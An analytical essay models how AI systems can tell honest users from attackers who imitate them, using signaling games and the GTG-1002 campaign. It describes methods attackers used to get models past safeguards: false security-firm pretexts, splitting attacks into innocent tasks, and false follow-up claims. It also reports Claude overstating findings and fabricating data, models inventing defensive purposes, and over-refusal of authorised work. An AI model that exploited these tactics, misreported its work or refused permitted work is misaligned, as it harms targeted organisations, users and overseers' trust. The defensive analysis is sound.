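# Inferring Intent When Attackers Imitate Honest Users: A Signaling-Game Analysis

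## Telling honest users from attackers who copy them

A signaling game models an encounter in which one side knows something the other wants to know. The informed side first does or shows something, and the other side draws a conclusion from it and responds. Economists have used such models since the 1970s to explain hiring. The models also apply to an AI system that serves the public. Most people who ask such a system to look for weaknesses in a computer network have ordinary reasons, but a few are attackers, who have good reason to sound like the rest.

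In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a case of this kind in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the programming tool Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators posed as employees of a legitimate cybersecurity firm and said they were doing defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The pretence worked long enough for the campaign to get started, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it.

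Anthropic noticed that activity in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and wrote in its shorter announcement that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

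Outside researchers doubted much of this. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other organisations could use to look for the same intruders. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a round-up of the reaction, noted that the company also did not name the victims or explain how it had tied the attackers to China. A Chinese government spokesman said that China does not support hacking. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa questioned the 90 percent figure and thought the AI system had worked under human direction. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, also suspected exaggeration but found some details credible, including the splitting of tasks.

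These doubts concern how much AI agents could do alone in late 2025, and most of them don't dispute that the attackers deceived the model. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raised an objection closer to that question. In a remark reprinted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can. That may be a good reason to distrust the story. But if the story is true, it could mean that the attackers had become better than honest professionals at appearing legitimate.

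A request for a list of a network's weak points could come from an intruder or from a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that its answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. The *defender*, meaning the AI system and the company that provides it, sees the request and has to grant or refuse it. An *honest user* wants the service for a legitimate purpose, while a *mimic* has a harmful purpose and copies honest users to get served.

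### Why sorting people differs from sorting pictures

Attackers who imitate honest users have a stake in how they are classified, and they choose their behaviour with the classification rule in mind. This is a problem for the usual method of labelling the harmful requests in old data and training a system to pick out the features that distinguish them. That method works well when the things being classified have no such stake. A skin lesion, for example, looks the same whatever rule the dermatologist applies.

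Suppose 2 percent of the people who ask for help with a network scan are mimics, and in the defender's records 90 percent of honest users and 30 percent of mimics mention a professional reason. The defender can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how likely a person who mentions a reason is to be a mimic. Out of 1,000 requests, 980 come from honest users, and 882 of those mention a reason. The other 20 come from mimics, and 6 of those mention one. The probability is therefore 6/888, or about 0.7 percent, so the defender is less cautious with anyone who gives a reason.

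Once the mimics learn that mentioning a reason helps, all 20 start to do it. The probability that a sender who mentions a reason is a mimic becomes 20/902, or about 2.2 percent, so mentioning one, which used to be evidence of honesty, is now very weak evidence against it. The defender's records were accurate when collected, but they became inaccurate because the defender's use of them led the mimics to change their behavior.

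Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, compares mimicry to bluffing in poker. His cases range from teenagers with fake driving licences to Tutsi who tried to pass as Hutu during the Rwandan genocide, so the mimics are not always wrongdoers. In each case, somebody decides whether to pass as a member of another group, and a target decides whether to spend resources investigating. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Passing stops being worthwhile if targets always investigate and are good at it, and investigating stops being worthwhile if hardly anyone tries to pass.

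In game theory, a sender's *type* is what only the sender knows, here whether they are an honest user or a mimic. A *signal* is anything the defender can observe about the sender, such as words, conduct, credentials or payment. The defender's *belief* is the probability it gives to each type after seeing the signal. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a settled state in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs and the other side's behaviour, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how people actually behave. A defender that still puts the risk at 0.7 percent after every mimic has learned the phrase is not in equilibrium, because its belief is out of date.

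This definition leaves open what the defender should believe after a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, because Bayes' rule cannot be applied to an event with zero probability. Different beliefs can support different equilibria, so one game may have many.

### Spence's schooling example

The standard illustration comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer faces two groups of workers. Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring, but it can see how much schooling they have. An amount y of schooling costs a Group I worker y in money and effort, but costs a Group II worker only y/2. Schooling does not raise productivity in this example and serves only as a signal to the employer.

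Say the employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches some standard y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody will then stop partway to the standard or go beyond it, since the extra schooling would earn nothing. A Group I worker skips school if the certain wage of 1 beats what is left after paying for the standard:

1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1.

A Group II worker goes to school if

2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2.

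Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The result is a *separating equilibrium*, in which the two types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. There are infinitely many of these equilibria, one for each standard in that range. In each, the employer's belief that schooling identifies productive workers comes true because workers respond to the pay scale based on that belief.

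Schooling works as a signal only if it costs less for the people it is meant to identify, which Spence calls the critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, they would all respond to the pay scale in the same way, and employers couldn't use schooling to tell them apart.

Spence adds that the model also has equilibria in which the employer stays uncertain, for example when the standard is lower. If 40 percent of the workers belong to Group I, the average worker produces 1.6. If the standard is 0.5 and everybody meets it, the employer pays everybody 1.6. A Group I worker then keeps 1.1 after the cost of schooling, which is more than the wage of 1 without it, so even Group I finds school worthwhile. In this *pooling equilibrium*, both types pay for the same signal, and the employer learns nothing from it about which type a worker is.

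If the standard rises to 0.8 and all of Group I goes to school, each member keeps only 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, less than the 1 they would earn by staying away. If none of them goes, schooled workers earn 2, so a Group I worker could go and keep 1.2. Neither pattern is stable, but there is a *hybrid equilibrium* in which 37.5 percent of Group I goes to school. Schooled workers then produce 1.8 on average, so each earns 1.8, and a Group I worker ends up with 1 whether or not they go. Spence's employer can respond to a partly reliable signal with an intermediate wage, but a defender that can only say yes or no must grant some of the requests that carry the signal and refuse others.

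Perfect sorting can also leave every worker worse off. At a standard of 1.5, Group II workers keep 1.25 and Group I workers keep 1. Without schooling, every worker would have earned 1.6.

In the hybrid outcome that Fearon analyses, where the target investigates some people and lets others through, the share of mimics among those showing the signal depends only on the target's payoffs. It equals what the target loses by carrying out an investigation divided by the average loss that investigating a mimic prevents. If the target loses 1 unit per investigation and 50 per missed mimic, and investigations catch half the mimics they examine, the share is 1/25, or 4 percent. Doubling the loss from a missed mimic lowers the share to 2 percent, but doubling what mimics gain by passing leaves it unchanged, because the target investigates more often.

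This does not always hold. When potential mimics are few or harmless, the target checks nobody. When the stakes are high and investigations are only moderately accurate, the target may check everybody, and mimicry then rises with the stakes again. Fearon also assumes, for convenience, that an investigation never mistakes a genuine group member for a mimic. That assumption is too optimistic for an AI system that judges people by a few lines of text.

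### Signs of trustworthiness, real and copied

The employer in Spence's model knows what schooling costs each group, but someone deciding whether to trust a stranger usually has to work out first which signs to look at. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta took up that question in "Trust in Signs" (2001), a chapter in *Trust in Society*, edited by the sociologist Karen Cook. The obvious problem of trust is whether a person will do what you are counting on. Because people can't see honesty directly, they judge it by signs, and then have to decide whether to trust those signs. Cook reports that Bacharach and Gambetta regard this "secondary problem of trust" as the central one.

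Beckert's *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* explains that Bacharach and Gambetta call the hidden qualities *krypta* and the observable signs *manifesta*. Their test, which comes directly from Spence, is that a sign is secure against mimicry if, and only if, displaying it is worthwhile for people who have the hidden quality but not for opportunists. Gambetta later applied the framework to taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who have to judge at the kerb whether a stranger wants a ride or wants to rob them.

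GTG-1002's pretence fails the second half of that test. The hidden quality was a genuine engagement to test somebody's defences, and the sign was a claim to have one, which anyone can make as easily as a real tester can.

Beckert doubts that even costly signs separate honest people from dishonest ones as neatly as the framework suggests. People who want to win trust learn which signs matter and invest in them, so the signs multiply and each one distinguishes less. He also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest party may be willing to spend more on looking trustworthy than an honest one. That can happen whenever deception is more profitable than honest dealing, and the result is pooling. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on price alone, because a fee that deters a curious amateur may burden a graduate student without deterring an intelligence service.

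### Signaling and screening

In a signaling game, the side with private information moves first. For example, workers get schooling, and an employer then uses it to judge them. In *screening*, the side without the information moves first by setting the terms, and the others sort themselves by what they choose. An insurer screens drivers when it offers a lower premium to those who agree to pay more of any claim themselves, which should appeal more to careful drivers than to reckless ones.

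AI providers encounter both signaling and screening. GTG-1002's operators were signaling when they volunteered an account of who they were. Vetted access programmes are a form of screening, because the provider loosens restrictions for users who first pass a check.

The costs matter in the same way whichever side moves first, but the order affects how much sorting costs. In Spence's example, a market could settle on a standard of 1.9 and stay there, at a cost of 0.95 to Group II, even though a standard just above 1 would separate the groups for about half that. Whoever sets the terms can choose the lower standard. If that side also commits to its terms and the other side observes them before acting, the model becomes a Stackelberg game. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes Stackelberg games as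 a frequent choice for modelling attackers who watch and react to a defender's strategy.

### Notation and a running example

The rest of the analysis needs only a few symbols. Their values are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H, M | the two types, honest user and mimic | – |
| p | share of mimics among senders | varies |
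| b | defender's gain from serving an honest user | 1 |
| h | defender's loss from serving a mimic | 99 |
| v_H | what service is worth to an honest user | 10 |
| v_M | what service is worth to a mimic | 100 |
| e | size of the signal | varies |
| k_H | cost to an honest user per unit of signal | 2 |
| k_M | cost to a mimic per unit of signal | 30 |

The defender neither gains nor loses by refusing a request. Signaling lowers a sender's payoff by the same amount whether or not the request succeeds, so an honest user's payoff is v_H − k_H·e if the defender grants the request and −k_H·e if it refuses. A mimic's payoffs have the same form, with v_M and k_M in place of v_H and k_H.

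When h is 99 and b is 1, serving one mimic cancels the benefit of serving 99 honest users, so small changes in the defender's belief matter a great deal. In the network-scan example, granting requests that mentioned a professional reason gained the defender about 0.32 per request on average when only 6 of the 20 mimics mentioned one. Once all 20 did, the same policy lost about 1.2 per request.

The example also includes Dasgupta's worry, since service is worth ten times as much to a mimic as to an honest user, but signals cost the mimic fifteen times as much. A signal of size 1 costs an honest user 2 and a mimic 30, which leaves a mimic who gets served with a net gain of 70. GTG-1002's operators faced an even lower cost. Typing an employer's name takes almost no effort, whether or not the claim is true, so k_H and k_M are both practically zero for that signal.

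## The basic game, and why stated intentions carry little information

Economists call a signal *cheap talk* when both attackers and honest users can send it without effort or penalty and the defender can't check it. Most of what people tell an AI system about themselves is cheap talk: that they are a nurse, that the code is for a class, that their employer has approved the scan. A game with only cheap talk is the simplest version of the defender's problem, and in its solution the defender learns little from what users say about their intentions.

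Suppose the defender reads a message m and grants the request with probability g(m). In the running example, an honest user who sends m can expect a payoff of 10 × g(m), and a mimic can expect 100 × g(m). The mimic has more to gain, but both payoffs rise with g(m) and depend on nothing else, so both types want to send whichever message the defender grants most often. In equilibrium, all the messages that people send therefore have the same chance of success, so the defender's action can't depend on the message. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they're good.

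Free talk isn't always useless. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows some number and a receiver who chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it a little higher. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

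Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sender wants an action 0.05 above it. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reports which of three ranges the number is in, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of that range (0.07, 0.30 or 0.73). A sender whose number is 0.10 wants an action of 0.15. Truthfully reporting the lowest range gets 0.07, which is too low, but claiming the middle range gets 0.30, which is further from 0.15, so the sender tells the truth.

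In the defender's game, the mimic wants exactly the response that the honest user wants. A bigger lie can't push the defender's response past what the mimic wants, so the mimic has no reason to limit the size of the lie.

### The defender's rule

Since the message gives the defender nothing to act on, it has to decide from p, the share of mimics among senders. On average, granting a request gains (1 − p)b from honest users and loses ph to mimics, so the defender should grant if

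(1 − p)b > ph, which means p < b/(b + h).

With b = 1 and h = 99, the threshold is 1 percent. In the network-scan example, 2 percent of senders are mimics, so a defender who served 1,000 requests would gain 980 and lose 1,980. The defender therefore refuses everybody, including 980 honest people. If 0.5 percent of senders were mimics, the defender would gain 995 and lose 495, so it would serve everybody, including five mimics.

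The threshold falls as the harm rises, from 10 percent when h is 9 to 0.1 percent when h is 999. Once h is much larger than b, multiplying the harm by ten cuts the threshold to about a tenth. The threshold doesn't depend on how much either type wants the service, since neither v_H nor v_M appears in the rule.

Real defenders seldom know p this well. If their best estimate is between 0.5 and 2 percent, the rule gives opposite policies at the two ends. For very harmful requests, the decision depends on rates that are hard to measure at all.

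The rule also shows that people's stated reasons stay informative only while they don't affect the defender's decision. Suppose again that 90 percent of honest users and 30 percent of mimics mention a professional reason, but that mimics make up only 0.1 percent of senders. Among people who give no reason, about 0.7 percent are mimics, so the defender serves them too, and nobody has an incentive to change what they say. If mimics make up 0.5 percent of senders instead, about 3.4 percent of those who give no reason are mimics, and the defender would like to refuse them. But as soon as it does, the mimics start giving reasons.

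### Published models of chatbots and their users

*Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots* (Bimaj, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, applies a signaling game to a medical chatbot. The user is either honest or an attacker and sends a prompt that looks either benign or suspicious. The chatbot then allows the request, restricts it or asks for clarification. It gains r for allowing an honest request and loses r for restricting one. It loses k for allowing an attack and gains k for restricting one. The chatbot should allow the request if the probability of an attacker is at most r/(r + k), which is the rule above with r in place of b and k in place of h. The added rewards for correct refusals and penalties for wrong ones double both sides of the comparison, so they do not change the threshold.

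Bimaj's numbers lead to a far more permissive policy than those in the running example. Bimaj sets r at 2 and k at 1, so helping one honest patient offsets two successful attacks. The threshold is two thirds, and the working chatbot uses 0.65 when it has no more questions to ask, so it will answer some users who are more likely than not attackers. That could be reasonable for a chatbot whose worst answers do little damage, but Bimaj chose the values as representative and did not measure them.

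Before that final stage, the chatbot answers if the estimated probability is below 0.39, asks a question if it is between 0.39 and 0.79, and refuses if it is above 0.79. These cut-offs depend on how effective each question is. Bimaj assumes an effectiveness of 0.7 for the first question and 0.2 for the second, and calls both values heuristic. The formula for the value of asking appears to have r and k swapped, since it multiplies the honest share by k and the attackers' share by r. Correcting this would lower the first cut-off to about 0.28.

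A bigger difficulty is that the effectiveness of a question should be a result of the game, not an assumption. The answer to "What do you need this for?" is one more message that takes no effort to send. A mimic can give the same answer as an honest user, so in equilibrium the question achieves nothing unless a good answer is harder for the mimic to produce than for the honest user. The thesis defines separating and pooling equilibria but solves only the chatbot's side, taking the probability of an attacker as given. Bimaj discusses attackers who choose milder queries to avoid detection, and warns that they can use the clarification stage to learn what the system tolerates.

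The probability comes from the text of the query. ChatGPT scored 2,000 queries for how adversarial they looked, and Bimaj trained a classifier on those scores and applied it to about 10,000 queries. More than half of the 10,000 fell in the range where the chatbot asks a question. On 400 test queries, the classifier found only 57 percent of those in the attacker class, as defined by ChatGPT's scores. Even a perfect classifier would only have reproduced those scores, which rate the wording of a query rather than the chance that its sender means harm.

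*Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) models a different service, which sells predictions together with explanations of them. Malicious users gather explanations over many queries until they can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The game runs in continuous time. The honest and malicious types pool while the system takes the malicious user for an honest one, and they separate when that user's behaviour departs from the honest pattern. The system therefore detects the malicious user from a series of actions, which may be harder to fake than a stated intention.

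### How real models treat unverified claims

A defender that followed the theory would give no weight to a claim that anyone could make. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether language models meet that standard when they review refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. Each model received written criteria, a fact sheet marked as verified, and a note from the customer marked as unverified. In 130 of the cases, the request met every criterion except one, such as proof of ownership, and the fact sheet recorded that item as missing, so the right decision was to deny the request.

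The researchers then changed only the customer's note. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points over a neutral note. With reasoning switched off, a made-up fact that filled the gap raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 points in all four model families tested that way. Reasoning mostly removed the effect for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna and reduced it for Claude Haiku 5.5, but Seed-2.0-Mini did worse with reasoning on. Seed-2.0-Mini also approved 42.1 percent of requests that carried a forged note from a supervisor.

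The same lie worked better as a reply to a denial than as part of a new request. In one case, Haiku denied a claim for a broken stand mixer, and the customer replied that a receipt was attached. Nothing was attached, but Haiku approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt." When the identical text came with a fresh copy of the claim, Haiku denied the claim. In all seven combinations of model and reasoning setting in this comparison, the approval rate was 14 to 49 percentage points higher when the text followed a denial than when the same words came in a new request.

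A denial might pressure the reviewer to reconsider, so Yao and colleagues also removed it. They compared sending the false claim after a reviewer message containing only "Noted." with including the claim in the original request. The separate message did better in six of the seven settings, by up to 43 points, and the gap appeared again in four when they repeated the experiment. This may be because the models read a later message as more recent than the records. When the researchers added a line stating that the records had been rechecked and were unchanged, a significant gap remained only for Seed with reasoning on.

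Telling the models that everything the customer writes is unverified also helped, cutting approvals of follow-ups to a denial to 5.2 percent or less for three of the four families. But DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 45.3 percent when an earlier reviewer message had promised to consider more information. Haiku became too strict and turned down more requests whose fact sheet confirmed the missing item. GPT-6.1-Sol, the one frontier model in the study, approved none of the 130 bad requests in any condition. So the weakness isn't universal, but companies that handle many routine requests have an obvious reason to use the cheaper models.

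A bare claim about identity does worse. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim as unsupported. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write a test that only a real developer could pass. Claude declined. ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could show knowledge but not identity. The other three wrote a test, graded the answers that the researchers had prepared largely from public technical information, and accepted the user as a developer.

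The acceptance seems to have had little practical effect. Qwen and Mistral said, when asked, that it gave the user no new access, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and other secrets. This is weaker evidence than the approval study because it comes from staged conversations and, for Qwen and Mistral, from what the models said about their own permissions. Still, it shows how a model's own reasoning can lead it to treat words that anyone could type as a credential. The test only seemed like a check, because the same model wrote the questions and judged the answers, with no independent record to compare them against.

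Some models have overcorrected and refuse more often when users say their work is authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8 percent of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mentions from refused prompts, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7 percent. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers. Giving that association a little weight would be sensible, since a phrase that every mimic uses is weak evidence against the sender. But the policy can't last, because anyone who notices it, including mimics, will stop mentioning authorisation.

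Admitting to a bad purpose can make models more likely to refuse. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested a range of models with requests for help with research misconduct, and average refusals rose from 28.3 percent for the most covert wording to 79.4 percent for the most overt. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026), changing a request's stated goal from misleading others to improving the document lowered refusals across eight models only slightly, from 44.2 to 41 percent, although only 13 prompts tested that change. In the same study, openly stating which facts the user wanted to conceal raised refusals from 49 to 65 percent.

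A confession is believable because a mimic gains nothing by making a false one, and refusing people who confess does almost no harm to honest users. But such refusals catch only careless attackers, because any mimic who has used the system a few times will leave the confession out. Some models will then supply an innocent purpose. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), models explained afterwards why they had helped with a hacking task, and 69 percent of the explanations for the hardest version cited defensive purposes that the user had never mentioned. For three weaker models, a "security researcher" role in the prompt was enough to get their help.

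### What stated context is still good for

An AI system should still consider what people say about themselves. A nurse and a worried parent who ask about the same medicine need different answers, and neither gains by posing as the other. The user and the defender want the same thing in this case, so the user's unverified statements are informative for the reason Crawford and Sobel give.

Stated context becomes a problem when it gives access to something mimics want. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a drug. Two hundred are nurses who need the exact toxic dose, and five are mimics who want it too. The rest only want to know if their prescription is safe. If the defender gives the toxic dose to anyone who claims to be a nurse, all five mimics will make the claim. Their share then rises from 0.5 percent of everyone asking to 2.4 percent of those who claim to be nurses, well over the 1 percent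 threshold. The defender can safely let a claim change an answer's vocabulary or level of detail, as long as the change doesn't make the answer more dangerous in a mimic's hands.

A moral argument also supports taking people at their word. Someone who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows, like a customer who deceives a pharmacist. In the model, the defender then counts less of the harm as its own loss. If it counts a loss of 49 instead of 99, its threshold rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. But the victim suffers the same harm either way. The argument is therefore most persuasive for small harms and for harms that fall mainly on the person who lied, and it does little to justify helping with a weapon that could kill thousands.

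The defender can't treat two people differently when they send the same words, so each decision is a policy for everyone who might send them. The defender therefore considers the whole group of likely senders, and the worst that any of them could do with the answer, rather than one person's hidden motives. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might come mostly from people who want to avoid an accident. If h is 4, the defender should answer even if nearly a fifth of the senders mean harm. For help with making a virus more contagious, h might be 999,999, and one mimic in a million would be enough to justify a refusal.

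The content of a request carries information that a stated purpose lacks, because changing the request changes what the sender gets. A mimic who needs a working exploit can't get one by asking for a history of computer viruses. This limits mimics less than it seems to, because they can split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did.

### Limiting the answer

The game so far allows only two responses, but a chatbot has others. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, distinguishes five: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to another topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance here means giving general information that nobody could act on directly, without saying that anything is missing.

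A partial answer can be worth giving when the defender would otherwise refuse everyone. Suppose it gains the defender 0.6 instead of 1 when an honest user receives it, and loses 9 instead of 99 when a mimic does. If 2 percent of 1,000 requests come from mimics, answering them all in full loses 1,000, refusing them all yields 0, and giving partial answers to all gains 408. The full answer is still best when mimics make up less than about 0.44 percent of requests, and refusal is best above 6.25 percent. Between those rates, the defender does best by giving everyone the partial answer, which doesn't require telling mimics from honest users. The partial answer helps because it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If it halved both, refusal would still be best above 1 percent, as it is when the only alternative is a full answer.

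OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer in roughly this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts asking for the same details of an electrical circuit for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse requests that looked malicious, refused the blunter prompt but gave full specifications in reply to the more technical one. OpenAI's post for general readers, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, notes that such a question could come from someone planning a July 4th display or from someone building explosives.

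With *safe completions*, safety training focuses on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then, during reinforcement learning, each response gets a reward equal to its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A complete set of bomb instructions scores zero for safety, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward because it is not very helpful. The best available response is usually the most useful one that stays within the rules. OpenAI also changed the rules, which are now based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. A user who openly states a harmful aim still gets a refusal, even for general information.

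Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also stronger in other ways, so they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of its answers safe, against 87 percent for the other version. They found it more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

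Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the game, the training lowered h.

OpenAI tested its own models on prompts from existing traffic, so these results are weak evidence about attackers who have had time to adapt. The helpfulness scores may also overstate the method's benefits, because an answer could earn 3 out of 4 for offering a good alternative. GPT-5's reply to the pyrogen question referred the user to the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed pyrotechnician, so a professional who needed the numbers would not have received them.

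Some partial answers still include the dangerous part. *RefusalBench* (2026) identified nine models that refused fewer than half of its dual-use biology prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. Some of these partial answers steered the user to harmless related information, but others contained a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer on top, and these are nearly as harmful as complete answers.

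Later work still uses refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests are refused, but adds explanations and safer alternatives to the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a newer OpenAI model answered 99 percent of safe biology prompts but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90 percent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, a model trained to refuse fewer dual-use requests about hacking. Only people who have passed the checks of OpenAI's Daybreak programme can use it.

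## When an honest signal separates the two types

A mimic can type a false job title without effort or expense. Getting a professional reference or paying a large deposit is a greater burden, and the defender may learn something from who is willing to do it. But mimics may want the service more than honest users do, so a signal that is a greater burden for them won't necessarily keep them out.

### The cost-to-value condition

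Suppose the defender grants every request that carries a signal of size e and refuses every request without one. An honest user who sends the signal pays k_H·e for service worth v_H, so sending it is worthwhile if

k_H·e ≤ v_H, which means e ≤ v_H/k_H.

A mimic stays away if

k_M·e ≥ v_M, which means e ≥ v_M/k_M.

(When the two sides are equal, the sender has no preference. Assume that honest users then send the signal and mimics don't.)

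If e meets both conditions, everybody who sends the signal is honest and everybody who doesn't is a mimic. The defender is right to treat them differently, and nobody wants to change what they do, so this is a separating equilibrium. It needs a signal of at least v_M/k_M and at most v_H/k_H, and such a signal exists only if

k_M/k_H ≥ v_M/v_H.

The left side is the signal's cost to a mimic divided by its cost to an honest user, and the right side is the service's value to a mimic divided by its value to an honest user. Spence only needed to assume that schooling costs productive workers less, because both groups in his model value the higher wage equally. If mimics value the service ten times as much as honest users do, the signal has to cost them at least ten times as much.

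In the running example, the signal costs mimics 15 times as much as it costs honest users, but mimics value access only 10 times as much. Any signal level between 100/30 = 3.33 and 10/2 = 5 therefore separates the two types. At a level of 4, the signal costs an honest user 8, which is less than the 10 that access is worth to them, and costs a mimic 120, which is more than the 100 they would gain. If 2 percent of 1,000 senders are mimics, the defender serves all 980 honest users and no mimics, whereas it had to refuse everyone when it could rely only on what senders said.

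If k_M is 15 instead of 30, perhaps because mimics have found a cheaper supplier of forged references, the signal still costs them 7.5 times as much as it costs honest users, but it no longer separates the two types. Honest users break even at a signal of 5, where mimics still gain 25, and mimics don't break even until 6.67. Requiring a stronger signal doesn't help the defender, because honest users drop out before mimics do.

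Both types pay the same flat fee, so it separates them only if mimics value access no more than honest users do. That may be true of spammers, who earn very little from each message, but is unlikely for someone who plans to break into a bank.

Real mimics also differ from one another. Suppose 18 of the 20 mimics are like those in the running example, but the other two work for a group that values access at 1,000. Those two would send any signal up to 33, far above the highest an honest user would send. A signal of 3.4 still keeps out the other 18, so mimics make up 2/982, or about 0.2 percent, of the people who send it. That is below the 1 percent threshold, so the defender can serve everyone who signals, for a gain of 980 − 198 = 782. An imperfect signal can therefore be well worth having, unless the best-funded mimics also do the most damage. If the defender loses 999 by serving each of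 the two, its losses exceed its gains and it has to refuse everybody again.

### Signals too small to separate

The defender can't always choose the size of a signal. Suppose the only signal available has size 1, and 2 percent of senders are mimics. If the defender grants every request that carries the signal, a mimic gains 70 by copying it, so all the mimics copy it and the defender would rather refuse. If the defender refuses every such request, the mimics stop copying the signal, and any requests that still carry it are honest ones that the defender would like to grant.

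The hybrid equilibrium ends this cycle. The defender grants just enough of the requests to leave mimics with nothing to gain or lose by copying. Copying costs them 30 and access is worth 100, so it grants 30 percent. For the defender to be willing to grant some requests and refuse others, mimics must make up exactly 1 percent of the people who signal, or one for every 99 honest users. With 980 honest users, that makes 9.9 mimics out of 20. As a formula, the proportion of mimics who copy the signal is

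(1 − p)b/(p·h) = 0.98/1.98, or about 49 percent.

Honest users keep signaling because they expect a net gain of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. This again depends on the cost-to-value condition. If k_M were 15, the defender could grant only 15 percent of requests without attracting every mimic, and an honest user would lose 0.5 on average by signaling. Honest users would then stop signaling, and the defender would again refuse everyone.

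At size 1, the defender serves 294 honest users and about three mimics. The benefit and the harm cancel out, so the defender does no better than by refusing everyone. The next table gives the outcome for other sizes, with k_M at 30 and p at 2 percent.

| Size of signal | Mimics who copy it | Share of signaled requests granted | Honest user's net gain | Defender's gain per 1,000 senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
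| 1 | 49% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 49% | 90% | 3 | 0 |
| 3.33 | 0% | 100% | 3.33 | 980 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 2 | 980 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 980 |

Honest users benefit from a larger signal until its size reaches 3.33. Each extra unit lowers their payoff by 2 but lets the defender grant another 30 percent of requests, which raises their payoff by 3. The number of mimics who copy the signal doesn't change until the size reaches 3.33, when they all stop. Above that size, a larger signal only lowers honest users' payoff.

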